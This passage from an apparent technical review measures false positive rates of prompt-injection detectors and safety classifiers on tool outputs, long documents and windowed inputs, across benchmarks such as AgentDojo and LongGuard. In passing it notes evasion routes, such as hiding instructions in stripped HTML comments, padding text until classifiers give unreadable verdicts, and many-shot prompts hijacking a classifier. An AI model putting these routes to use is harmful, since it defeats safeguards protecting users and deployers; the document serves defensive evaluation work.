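Test scores can also be misleadingly high when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, an ICLR workshop paper, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin then trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on that one, and the AUROC fell to 0.912.

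Format probably accounts for part of the gap. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector can often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. It could learn, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. A deployer should therefore measure the false positive rate on text from a source the detector has never seen.

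Finally, the measurement goes out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from ten months of 2023 for *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

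This kind of retraining could make false positives on an unusual document type worse. If the detector wrongly flags tutoring logs, it will add them to its training data as attacks and become more likely to flag similar logs. The average FPR might barely change, because tutoring logs are rare in public chatbot traffic. Piet and colleagues did not test this, but the risk is a good reason to have people check some of the flagged texts before each retraining. The deployer should also remeasure the FPR whenever the traffic changes, for instance after the support team starts pasting in whole chats.

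### How many documents a test needs

Suppose a detector passes all *n* harmless documents in a test. If its true FPR were *f*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter flags none of *n* harmless documents, its true false positive rate (FPR) is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For LLaDA-Guard, which flagged none of the 339 NotInject prompts, the upper limit is about 0.9%. Showing that an FPR is under 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless documents with no false positives, or about 4,700 with one.

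The rule assumes that the documents are a random, independent sample of the traffic. Three thousand FAQs that share one company's template count as far fewer than 3,000 independent documents, because a detector that reacts to the template will flag all of them or none. The rule also fails if the tester adjusts the threshold until no false positives remain.

The dataset published with *SoK* contains 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources, enough to measure an FPR far below 0.1%. But a million short requests would only establish the rate for short requests. Establishing a limit of 0.1% for FAQs would take about 3,000 of them, more than most shops have. A limit of 1%, which takes about 300 documents, is a more realistic aim for a single document type.

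### The four document types

PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera (2024), comes closest to testing filters on long everyday documents. Its 3,007 English inputs include public documents, chats and harmless texts that look like injections. It also places some attacks inside much longer documents, so they can't be identified by length alone.

The chats may be single messages rather than transcripts, however. One description calls them chats between users and agents, but Lakera's announcement calls them genuine user messages to chatbots. Lakera keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it, and publishes one overall score per detector, which doesn't show how many chats or documents the detector blocked.

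Li and Liu report results on PINT's harmless inputs as a whole. Lakera's own product flagged 0.8% of them, ProtectAI v2 2.8%, InjecGuard 4.6%, PromptGuard 53% and Deepset 83%. These figures combine the documents and chats with the deliberately difficult texts, so the rate for documents alone could be higher or lower.

Other benchmarks leave out long dialogues by design. Jacob and colleagues drew many of their harmless examples from two large collections of chatbot conversations, but kept only the first turn of each. This was a sensible way to isolate the user's original request, but it also removed the multi-turn format that makes a pasted chat look like an attack.

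### A paired test

A fairly small experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would collect real documents of each type, make four versions of each document, and run the filter on them with a threshold set beforehand on other text.

| Layout | Attack added? | Meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | False positive |
| Plain prose | No | False positive without the layout |
| Original | Yes | Correct, if the clean original passes |
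| Plain prose | Yes | Correct, if the clean prose passes |

In the prose version, "Customer: Can I return sale items?" and its answer would become "Customers can return sale items within 30 days." The subject stays the same, so if the filter blocks the two clean versions at different rates, the layout is probably the cause.

Suppose a detector flags 24 of 300 interviews only in their original layout and another four only as prose. The other 272 get the same result in both formats, so the original layout adds a net 20 false positives, or 6.7 percentage points. If layout made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to four would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

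A detector that blocks every transcript would catch every attack hidden in one, so it would get a perfect detection score on an ordinary benchmark. It would get no credit in the paired test, which includes each transcript with and without an attack, because it would also block the clean copies.

Rewriting a dialogue as prose without speaker labels will usually shorten it and may change its perplexity, which would affect a rule like NVIDIA's, so the tester should keep the two versions about equally long and report the perplexity of both. A person should also check that the rewriting hasn't introduced suspicious words. A third version that keeps the questions and answers but removes the speaker labels would show whether the detector reacts to the labels or to the alternation between speakers.

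A planted instruction, such as a request to reveal customer data, works as the attack in either layout. A many-shot jailbreak is harder to test this way because turning its exchanges into prose might stop it from working. The tester would have to try both versions on the main model first and leave out any pair in which only one succeeds.

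## Fifteen detectors tested on ordinary tool outputs

Much of what an AI agent reads is tool output, such as database records, calendar entries and one-line confirmations from a bank. Some detectors that rarely flag ordinary prose flag this material very often. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (not the Liu who co-wrote *InjecGuard*) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs and measured false positive rates from 0% to over 90%. When Liu changed the layout or labelling of some texts but not their content, one detector's rate fell by a factor of almost twenty. This is the most direct evidence available that form causes false positives, although the texts were records from simulated tools, not FAQs or transcripts.

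### Replaying the correct tool calls

Measuring a false positive rate requires text that is certain to be harmless. Liu got it from two benchmarks for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 tasks such as summarising a day's appointments or paying a bill. Each task comes with the list of tool calls that solves it. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and has similar lists for 675 tasks.

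Liu ran the listed calls on data containing no attacks and saved each output exactly as an agent would receive it. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Because the data contained no attacks, every flag is a false positive. Liu used no language model, so an agent's mistakes can't affect the result. AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML and τ-bench as JSON, two common ways of writing data as field names followed by values.

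Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs, because the system would then either drop the output or stop and ask a person. *RAISED* (2026), which uses one of the same detectors, replaces the whole flagged output with a notice that the data is missing. An agent that needs to pay a bill would get this notice instead of the bill. Some agents could presumably finish the task without a dropped confirmation message, so the share of blocked tasks may slightly overstate the share that fail.

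For comparison, Liu tested the detectors on 7,504 harmless passages of 80 to 220 words. About a third came from README files (the pages that introduce software projects), a third from business emails and a third from educational web pages.

To measure detection, Liu planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the same calls, and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack text failed because YAML breaks long lines in new places. Every output containing one common attack was labelled harmless, so detecting that attack would have been counted as a false positive. Anyone building a similar test from their own logs could easily make the same mistake.

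### How often the detectors flagged harmless outputs

The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. PIGuard was formerly called InjecGuard, Prompt Guard comes from Meta, and Horizon-Labs is a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs. The false positive rates and blocked tasks are for the default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | FPR, general text | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Tasks blocked, τ-bench |
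|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but a company that deployed it would lose more than two-thirds of its agent's tasks. Tests on emails alone would suggest that it hardly ever blocks harmless text.

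Qualifire Sentinel showed the reverse pattern, flagging 18.2% of the general text but only 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs and none of those from τ-bench. A false positive rate measured on prose is therefore a poor guide to the rate on records, and probably to the rate on FAQs, which Liu didn't test.

A detector may flag many tool outputs for reasons other than their form. JasperLS flagged 78.5% of the AgentDojo outputs and 93.1% of the τ-bench outputs, but it also flagged 99.9% of the general text, so it seems to flag almost anything. Liu left out two other detectors, Deepset and Fmops, because they flagged every README passage. Fmops also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

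An AgentDojo task has about 3.5 outputs on average, so a false positive rate of 30% per output is enough to block most tasks. Prompt Guard 1 had the highest rate per output of the five detectors but blocked fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard, because more of its errors fell within the same tasks.

Liu describes a detector's false positive behaviour as stable, because detectors with high rates on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, tended to have high rates on τ-bench, the other one tested. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For the share of attacks caught, it was only 0.28. But individual detectors' false positive rates still changed a lot between benchmarks. Prompt Guard 1 went from 31.9% on AgentDojo to 4.8% on τ-bench, and Prismor went from 6.5% to 46.2%. A deployer can use these results to rule out the worst detectors, but still has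 to measure the false positive rate on its own tools.

The zeros in the table are also less precise than they look, because outputs from one tool share a format and so aren't independent tests.

### "Password updated."

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The tool that changes the password returns a single field, "message", with the value "Password updated." PIGuard gives this output a score of 1.00, the highest possible, so a system that drops flagged outputs or stops when it encounters one would fail the task.

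The message contains no instruction, and according to Liu, the other flagged outputs don't either. It contains the word "password", which often appears in attacks, and it has the braces, quotation marks and field name of a data record. The example alone can't show which of these triggered PIGuard. A slightly higher threshold wouldn't help, because an output with a score of 1.00 passes only if the detector is effectively off.

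Replaying the calls can't show how a working agent copes with such errors, but another benchmark supports Liu's ranking. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 shopping, software and household tasks. With no attacks present, GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a detector, 0% with ProtectAI v2, 10% with PIGuard and 60% with Prompt Guard 2. The difference between 53% and 60% is about four tasks and is probably noise. Three of the paper's six authors had also developed PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

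This benchmark provides less evidence about the effect of form than Liu's. Every task contains at least one helpful instruction that the agent must read, such as a request to log in before paying, and Li and colleagues attribute the failures to detectors that can't tell such instructions from attacks. The web pages' realistic HTML may also have added to the false positives, but no experiment separates the two causes.

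Correct flags also reduced the number of tasks completed. When attacks were present, GPT-4o completed 56% of its tasks without a detector and 21% with Prompt Guard 2, because the system discarded the whole output along with the attack. If someone planted one malicious line in the shop's FAQ, an agent with this setup would lose all sixty answers.

### Changing only the form

Liu tested three changes to the detectors' input. In each case, the underlying content stayed the same.

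| Change | Detector and texts | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove markup | PIGuard, README files | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| Remove markup | ProtectAI v2, README files | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Remove field names | PIGuard, AgentDojo | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Declare the source | Sheltron, AgentDojo | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Declare the source | Sheltron, τ-bench | 85.6% | 4.4% |

The README passages that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, links and badges (small status images). Liu's result suggests that the HTML, Markdown and table attacks in PIGuard's training data made it more likely to flag those formats. The result doesn't prove this, because removing markup also lowered ProtectAI v2's rate, and stripping links may remove suspicious words too.

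Removing the field names is a cleaner test because all the values remain. Doing so cut PIGuard's false positives by two-thirds, while the share of attacks it caught at the same threshold barely changed, from 73.1% to 74.3%. The field names evidently caused most of the false positives and did little to help PIGuard detect attacks.

The results of Sheltron, a small detector released in 2026, can change even when the text stays the same. Its input begins with special tokens for the speaker's role, how far to trust the text, and the type of source. Liu labeled the tool outputs first as "other" and then as tool results. On τ-bench, this label alone determined whether Sheltron flagged six outputs in seven or one in 23. The application sets the label, and the sample code in Sheltron's model card replaces any copies of the special tokens in the text, so an attacker shouldn't be able to forge it.

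Giving a detector more information didn't always help. Sheltron can also accept the user's request, though its model card doesn't document this. When Liu supplied the request, Sheltron flagged 26.0% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs instead of 10.6%, and 69.7% of the τ-bench ones instead of 4.4%. Sheltron had probably not seen inputs arranged like that in training.

These changes are attractive because the deployer can apply them to the detector's copy of the text and leave the agent's copy intact. Suppose the shop's support manager asks an agent to fetch the FAQ, and the website returns sixty records, each with a "question" field and an "answer" field. The application could remove the 120 field names and all the HTML tags before screening, then give the agent the original. The agent's summary would be as good as before, which is not the case when a host strips speaker labels from the text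 the model reads.

Cleaning creates a security risk, though, because an attacker could put an instruction in an HTML comment, which would be deleted from the detector's copy but not the agent's. The application would have to remove such hidden text from both copies or screen it separately. Liu didn't test such attacks.

### Why the attacks still got through

A detector can have a lower false positive rate at its default threshold and still be wrong too often to use. If 1% of outputs contained attacks, removing field names would raise PIGuard's precision on AgentDojo from about 4% to 10%, so about nine flags in ten would still be wrong. Liu therefore also measured how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 1%.

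| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Removing field names raised PIGuard's figure on AgentDojo only from 2.1% to 3.0%, and ProtectAI v2's from 0.5% to 13.2%. Declaring the source had cut the false positives at the default threshold, but it lowered Sheltron's AgentDojo figure from 30.3% to 20.1%.

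The cleaning helped with typical harmless outputs, but a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring ones. Liu planted three kinds of attack, and 195 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs never changed because they contained nothing an attacker could write. These 195 were the test's harmless examples, each counted three times. A false positive rate of 1% allows only one or two of them to be flagged. PIGuard flagged 39 at its default threshold and still flagged 13 after the field names were removed. Flagging only one or two would require a threshold above the scores of nearly all 13, and few attacks score higher than that.

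The figures in the last table are fairly imprecise because one unusual harmless output can move the threshold a long way. Liu also chose the threshold on the same outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors.

Liu doesn't discuss how often the detectors flagged clean outputs that an attacker could have altered, but this can be estimated from the counts. At the default threshold, PIGuard flagged 100 of all 339 clean outputs, including 39 of the 195 that an attacker couldn't alter. It must therefore have flagged about 61 of the other 144, or 42%. The same calculation gives 44% for ProtectAI v2. Those 144 outputs contain text from other people, such as emails and event descriptions, so they are closer to ordinary documents than a password confirmation is. Both detectors' false positive rates were more than twice as high on them as on the 195. Because the 1% threshold was set without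 them, the real false positive rate at that threshold could be well above 1%.

### What the training data explains

Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false positives. Its training data included five public datasets of attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched these and found none of the attacks from either benchmark. The detector can't have memorised the answers, so it more likely learned from many training records that braces and field names don't indicate an attack.

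PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, at a false positive rate of 1%. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which had different attack strings from the test but the same kinds of surrounding text.

A comparison within τ-bench suggests that training a detector on the surrounding text matters more than training it on the attack. Liu had planted 62 attacks from another collection in the shop's product names. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other attacks.

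A deployer who relied on BIPIA to choose a detector would have chosen badly. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai compared detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables in 2025 and recommended PIGuard. All the attacks were in emails or tables, while the harmless texts were prompts from WildGuard, a collection of requests to chatbots. A detector could therefore score well by flagging every email. Even so, PIGuard's precision on the emails was 79%, which implies it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

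Training data can't fully explain Liu's ranking. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it flagged 10.6% of the AgentDojo outputs. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none, although its model card mentions no such training. The detectors also differ in size, age and underlying model.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, avoided this problem by changing only the classifier's training data. Their classifiers are linear probes on the main model's internal activity as it works through AgentDojo tasks. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations, so a probe can learn that attacks arrive at a certain stage or make an output longer. Seven numbers describing position and length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the text or the model.

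Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of harmless input. One was the same moment in the same task without the attack. The other was a harmless notice inside the formatted block that the attacker would have used. They added examples of both to the training data, along with ordinary conversations and attacks in plain text. Across six open models, the median false positive rate changed as follows:

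| Training data | Same moment, no attack | Harmless notice in attack format |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 59% | 95% |
| With matched harmless examples | 17% | 11% |

Adding only the clean moments to the training data left the false positive rate on formatted notices at 89%, whereas adding only the formatted notices cut it to 12%. Harmless training examples apparently have to share the form that causes the errors. Someone who wants to stop a detector from blocking tutoring logs would therefore need to add harmless tutoring logs, since more emails or web pages are unlikely to fix the problem.

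However, in applications it hadn't trained on, the improved probe caught 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the usual data. These probes are meant to send suspicious outputs to a slower second check, so a false positive causes a delay but doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

The position of text in a prompt can mislead trained models as well as detectors. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist injection rejected harmless tasks more often when these came late in the prompt, with rates rising from below 10% to as high as 90%. These are refusals by the model rather than blocks by a filter, but the support manager might well run into them, since she pastes in sixty questions and answers before adding her request.

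### Meta's redesign of Prompt Guard

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 3.9%, on prompts from outside its training data. In Liu's test, it flagged 31.9% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs.

The two figures measure different things. Prompt Guard 1 sorts text into "jailbreak", "injection" and "benign", and Meta's 3.9% is for jailbreaks typed by users. Liu added the jailbreak and injection probabilities together, as Meta recommends for text from third parties, so the detector could flag an output for either. Even so, the rate on τ-bench was 4.8%, close to Meta's.

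A fairer comparison uses Meta's injection test, in which the harmless examples were the attack texts with the injections removed. Prompt Guard 1 detected 71.4% of attacks in that test at a false positive rate of 1%. In Liu's test at the same rate, it detected 9.5% on AgentDojo and 2.9% on τ-bench. Wan and colleagues advised developers to fine-tune the detector on their application's own prompts before using it. Liu didn't do this, so the poor results are partly what Meta had warned about.

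The second version appeared in April 2025 as part of a set of security tools that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, say Meta uses in production. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* lists four changes:

- The detector looks only for explicit jailbreaking techniques.
- The training data contains a wider range of harmless and malicious texts.
- A new training objective, an "energy-based" loss, is meant to help it cope with unfamiliar data.
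- A fix to the way it splits text into tokens counters attacks that exploit the splitting.

The narrower scope probably accounts for much of the drop in false positives. The "injection" label in version 1 covered any third-party text with embedded instructions, which harmless emails often contain. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* confirms that the new version drops this label and sorts text only into "benign" and "malicious". But Meta also widened the training data and changed the objective, and it has not published a test of each change, so either of these could matter just as much.

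The redesign worked well on both agent benchmarks. The larger model flagged two of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs and none of τ-bench's 1,533. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught over half of the attacks on each benchmark. Those detection rates are far below the 97.5% that Meta measured at the same false positive rate on a private dataset, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news report on LlamaFirewall.

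Narrowing the scope seems to have reduced detection elsewhere. On BIPIA, the larger version 2 caught 10.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 36.0% for version 1. Many BIPIA attacks are just requests to do an unrelated, harmless task, without typical jailbreak phrases. A deployer who cares mainly about false positives will still prefer version 2, but it misses many politely worded injections.

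Version 2's false positive rate is near zero on only some kinds of text. It was about 3% on NotInject, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested the smaller model on 2,386 harmless documents about security, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests, and the model flagged 21.3% of them. These documents quote or discuss attacks, so the errors come mainly from their wording. An interview with a security researcher could be wrongly flagged for the same reason, whatever its format.

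Meta still recommends fine-tuning version 2 on an application's own data, but this can teach the model to associate a new format with attacks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), fine-tuning the larger model on attacks hidden in various kinds of text raised its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia passages from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. The model also caught a larger share of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia passages, which suggests that it was learning to flag Wikipedia passages in general. An average over all the texts would have partly hidden this, so anyone who fine-tunes a detector should check the false positive rate for each document type after every round of training.

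### From tool outputs to long documents

Liu acknowledges that both agent benchmarks are simulations and that real web pages and database responses are messier. Because format alone changed the rates so much, the percentages will be different in a real deployment. The attacks were fixed texts from public collections. Attacks designed against a particular detector would get through more often, so the detection rates are upper limits, though this doesn't affect the false positive rates. Liu tested no commercial filters, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Lakera Guard.

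The tool outputs differ most from FAQs, exam sets, interviews and tutoring logs in length. A password confirmation has two words, and the README, email and web passages had at most 220, compared with about 4,800 in the shop's FAQ. AgentDojo includes some longer data, and its lists of Slack messages must look a little like a transcript, but Liu gives no separate rates for these.

The detectors also handle long texts differently. Liu ran PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 on only the first 512 tokens of each output, as their model cards specify. That would cover roughly the first five of the FAQ's sixty items, so either detector might pass the FAQ because it never processed the long run of exchanges. Prompt Guard splits a long text into pieces of 512 tokens and uses the highest score, so it would check the whole FAQ in about 13 pieces, any of which could trigger a false alarm.

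Liu's method would work on long documents, and it needs no attacks to measure false positives. A company could rerun its agent's past tool calls on data it trusts and count the flagged outputs and blocked tasks. It could then remove the field names, speaker labels or markup from the flagged outputs and run the detector again to find out how many of the false positives were due to format.

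## Safety classifiers on very long inputs

Length alone doesn't seem to make most safety classifiers flag harmless text, though NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity rule is an exception by design. In the broadest test, 15 classifier configurations flagged about as many harmless inputs at 32,768 words as at 256. False positives rise when a classifier stops giving readable verdicts, or when the system splits a text into pieces and blocks the whole text if one piece is flagged. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers of harmful content, so it applies only indirectly to format-based detectors.

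### Harmless samples inside longer texts

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 open classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. It took short samples labelled safe or unsafe from 17 public benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia text to reach one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. Each long text kept the label of its short sample as the correct answer.

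Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of unsafe inputs caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe inputs cleared changed by only 1.3 points. The paper describes the second change as a fall, but the figures in its table average out to a rise from 86.7% to 88.0%, so the average false positive rate went from about 13% to 12%. These false positive rates are high partly because some of the safe samples come from benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous.

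| Classifier | Safe cleared, 256 words | Safe cleared, 32,768 words | Unsafe caught, 256 words | Unsafe caught, 32,768 words | Unreadable verdicts, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.75% | 56.94% | 86.36% | 0.09% | 39.71% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 86.31% | 54.06% | 78.05% | 16.86% | 36.03% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 81.12% | 79.94% | 83.73% | 68.91% | 6.50% |
| PolyGuard | 67.19% | 77.81% | 91.86% | 50.32% | 0.00% |
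| Llama Guard 3 | 92.12% | 98.25% | 66.14% | 14.50% | 0.00% |
| ShieldGemma | 95.75% | 100.00% | 41.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Eleven of the 15 configurations cleared more safe inputs at the longest length than at the shortest, but this doesn't mean they became more accurate. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma flagged nothing, so it cleared every safe input but also missed every unsafe one. The filler dilutes harmful samples as well as safe ones that only sound harmful.

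A second experiment supports this explanation. When Chen and colleagues filled the text with copies of the unsafe sample instead of Wikipedia, average detection fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 51 for the Wikipedia filler. They didn't test repeated safe samples, which would have been closer to an FAQ or exam set, where every item resembles the one before and a suspicious feature may recur sixty times without being diluted.

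### Unreadable verdicts

Many of these classifiers are language models that write out a verdict for other software to read. On very long inputs, some write output that the software can't read as a verdict. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as a wrong answer, which makes it a false positive if the input was safe and a missed attack if it was unsafe.

Unreadable verdicts account for most of WildGuard's apparent decline. It failed to clear 43% of safe inputs at the longest length, but about 40% of its verdicts at that length were unreadable. If that share was the same for safe and unsafe inputs, WildGuard labeled only about 3% of the safe inputs unsafe and cleared 94% of those that received a readable verdict. By the same calculation, NemotronGuard V3 cleared about 85%, close to its 86% at the shortest length.

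The paper gives the unreadable share only for the longest inputs, so it's unclear how much of the decline at other lengths has the same cause. WildGuard's clearance rate had already dropped to 66% at 4,096 words, which is a little shorter than the shop's FAQ.

The software around the classifier determines whether an unreadable verdict harms the user. If it blocks inputs with unreadable verdicts, it blocks the support manager's FAQ even though the classifier never judged it harmful. If it lets them through, an attacker can get past the classifier by making the text long enough. A deployer should probably count unreadable verdicts separately, since changing the threshold won't fix them.

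Format can also cause unreadable verdicts. When Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on 320 many-shot jailbreaks, YuFeng-XGuard gave unreadable verdicts on 88.1% of them. They say the examples in the prompt had hijacked it, which suggests that the classifier was vulnerable to the same pattern as the model it was supposed to protect. Sixty harmless exchanges between a customer and an assistant might have a similar effect. The question-and-answer form would then directly cause a false positive if the system blocks inputs that get unreadable verdicts. All 320 prompts were attacks, so the experiment didn't test this.

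### The filler had already passed the classifiers

The Wikipedia text makes the results look better than they would on real documents. Chen and colleagues cut articles into passages of at most 2,048 characters and ran a set of classifiers on each passage, once as a prompt and once as a response. They discarded every passage that any classifier rated unsafe in either role.

Screening the filler text made sense, because a harmful passage in it would have made the "safe" label wrong. But the screening also removed harmless passages that these classifiers wrongly flag, which are the ones that cause false positives in practice. Users don't screen an interview or a chemistry exam this way before pasting it into a chatbot. The stable false positive rate therefore shows only that adding text the classifiers already accept does little to increase false positives. A real document of 30,000 words may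 still be more likely to be blocked than a short one.

In a smaller experiment, code, Chinese text or real chatbot conversations replaced the Wikipedia filler. With conversations as filler, six classifiers caught 68.7% of unsafe samples at 256 words and 27.3% at 32,768, so dilution affects dialogue too. These inputs are the closest in the paper to interviews and tutoring logs, but the paper doesn't report how many of the safe ones the classifiers cleared.

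### Scoring a text in windows

The usual remedy for dilution is to split a long text into windows, score each one separately, and use the highest score for the whole text. Meta recommends splitting long texts for Prompt Guard 2, which can't process them whole. A harmful paragraph is much easier to detect when it fills most of a window, but a single wrongly flagged window is enough to block a harmless document.

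If each window has a false positive rate of *f* and errors are independent, the rate for a document of *m* windows is:

$$\text{document FPR} = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

A transcript of 20,000 tokens, roughly an hour and forty minutes of talk, splits into 40 windows of 512 tokens. If each window has a 0.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in the transcript is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.025% per window, one-twentieth of the 0.5% rate.

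| FPR per window | Shop's FAQ (13 windows) | Transcript (40 windows) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.2% | 33.1% |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.025% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% on short prompts would annoy anyone who works with transcripts, even though it would look excellent in most published comparisons. Confirming a rate of 0.025% is also hard, because it requires about 12,000 harmless windows with no flags.

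Errors within one document, like errors on outputs from one tool, are rarely independent. Suppose the detector flags 10% of windows in the 5% of transcripts that have a certain format, and none in the others. The average is still 0.5% per window, but the detector now flags 4.9% of transcripts instead of the 18% expected if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where it flags either all the windows of a transcript or none, it flags only 0.5% of transcripts.

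So when errors are correlated, the classifier blocks fewer documents overall but repeatedly blocks the same people. In the first example, someone whose transcripts all have the format the classifier tends to flag would have 98.5% of them blocked.

One possible fix is to flag a document only if at least two windows exceed the threshold. With 40 independent windows, each with a 0.5% false positive rate, this would cut the false positive rate per document from 18% to 1.7%. It would help much less if the errors are correlated, because a transcript with one flagged window would probably have several. It would also let through an attack that fits inside a single window.

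### What windows do to harmless text

Chen and colleagues tested window scoring on the same long inputs. They split each text into windows that don't overlap and flagged the whole text if the classifier flagged any window. The table shows average false positive rates for six classifiers, with the number of windows in brackets. The figures for whole texts come from the published clearance rates.

| Length in words | Whole text | 512-word windows | 64-word windows |
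|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.7% | 14.2% (1) | 21.8% (4) |
| 1,024 | 16.3% | 16.6% (2) | 30.8% (16) |
| 4,096 | 18.6% | 22.2% (8) | 44.3% (64) |
| 16,384 | 17.0% | 29.7% (32) | 64.2% (256) |
| 32,768 | 15.8% | 34.9% (64) | 75.5% (512) |

The false positive rate barely changes with length when the classifier reads the whole text at once, but it climbs steadily when the text is split into windows. The number of windows seems to matter more than the number of words. Splitting 4,096 words into 64 windows produced more false positives than splitting 32,768 words into 64 windows, possibly because a 64-word window gives the classifier little context.

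These results fit the formula only loosely. In the longest texts, one of the 64 windows contains the safe sample and the other 63 contain filler. If errors were independent, each filler window would need an FPR of about 0.44% to raise the overall FPR from 14.2% to 34.9%. This is close to the 0.5% in the example, even though the filler had already passed a filter. But going from one window to two raised the overall FPR by 2.4 points, which implies an FPR of 2.8% for the extra window. At that rate, 64 windows would have produced false positives on about 86% of safe inputs.

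False positives accumulate much more slowly than the first few windows would suggest. Correlated errors are one likely reason. Averaging over six classifiers could have the same effect, because the most sensitive ones soon flag nearly everything, so their false positive rates can't rise much further. Some of the early increase may also come from window boundaries that split the safe sample. Deployers should measure the false positive rate on whole documents, because extrapolating from the rate for single windows could be very inaccurate.

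For practical use, Chen and colleagues propose choosing the window size according to the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. On held-out inputs, this raised the average FPR from 16.9% to 29.4%. It also raised the share of unsafe inputs caught from roughly 53% to 84%, judging by the published precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall). They call this a controlled trade-off, since precision fell only from 82% to 80%. However, more than half of their inputs were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, using windows would catch about 30 more unsafe inputs in every 10,000 inputs and block about 1,240 more harmless ones, or about 40 for each extra unsafe input caught. Precision would be about 3% with or without windows.

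Splitting texts into windows didn't always increase false positives. On one set of long model responses, the FPR fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The classifier may have produced fewer unreadable verdicts on shorter pieces, though the paper doesn't break down the errors. Another method in the paper keeps the text whole and sharpens the focus of the parts of the classifier that best pick out the harmful passage. It had an FPR of 21.9% on the main test and caught about 71% of unsafe inputs. Customers of a commercial filter can't use this method because it requires access to the classifier's internals.

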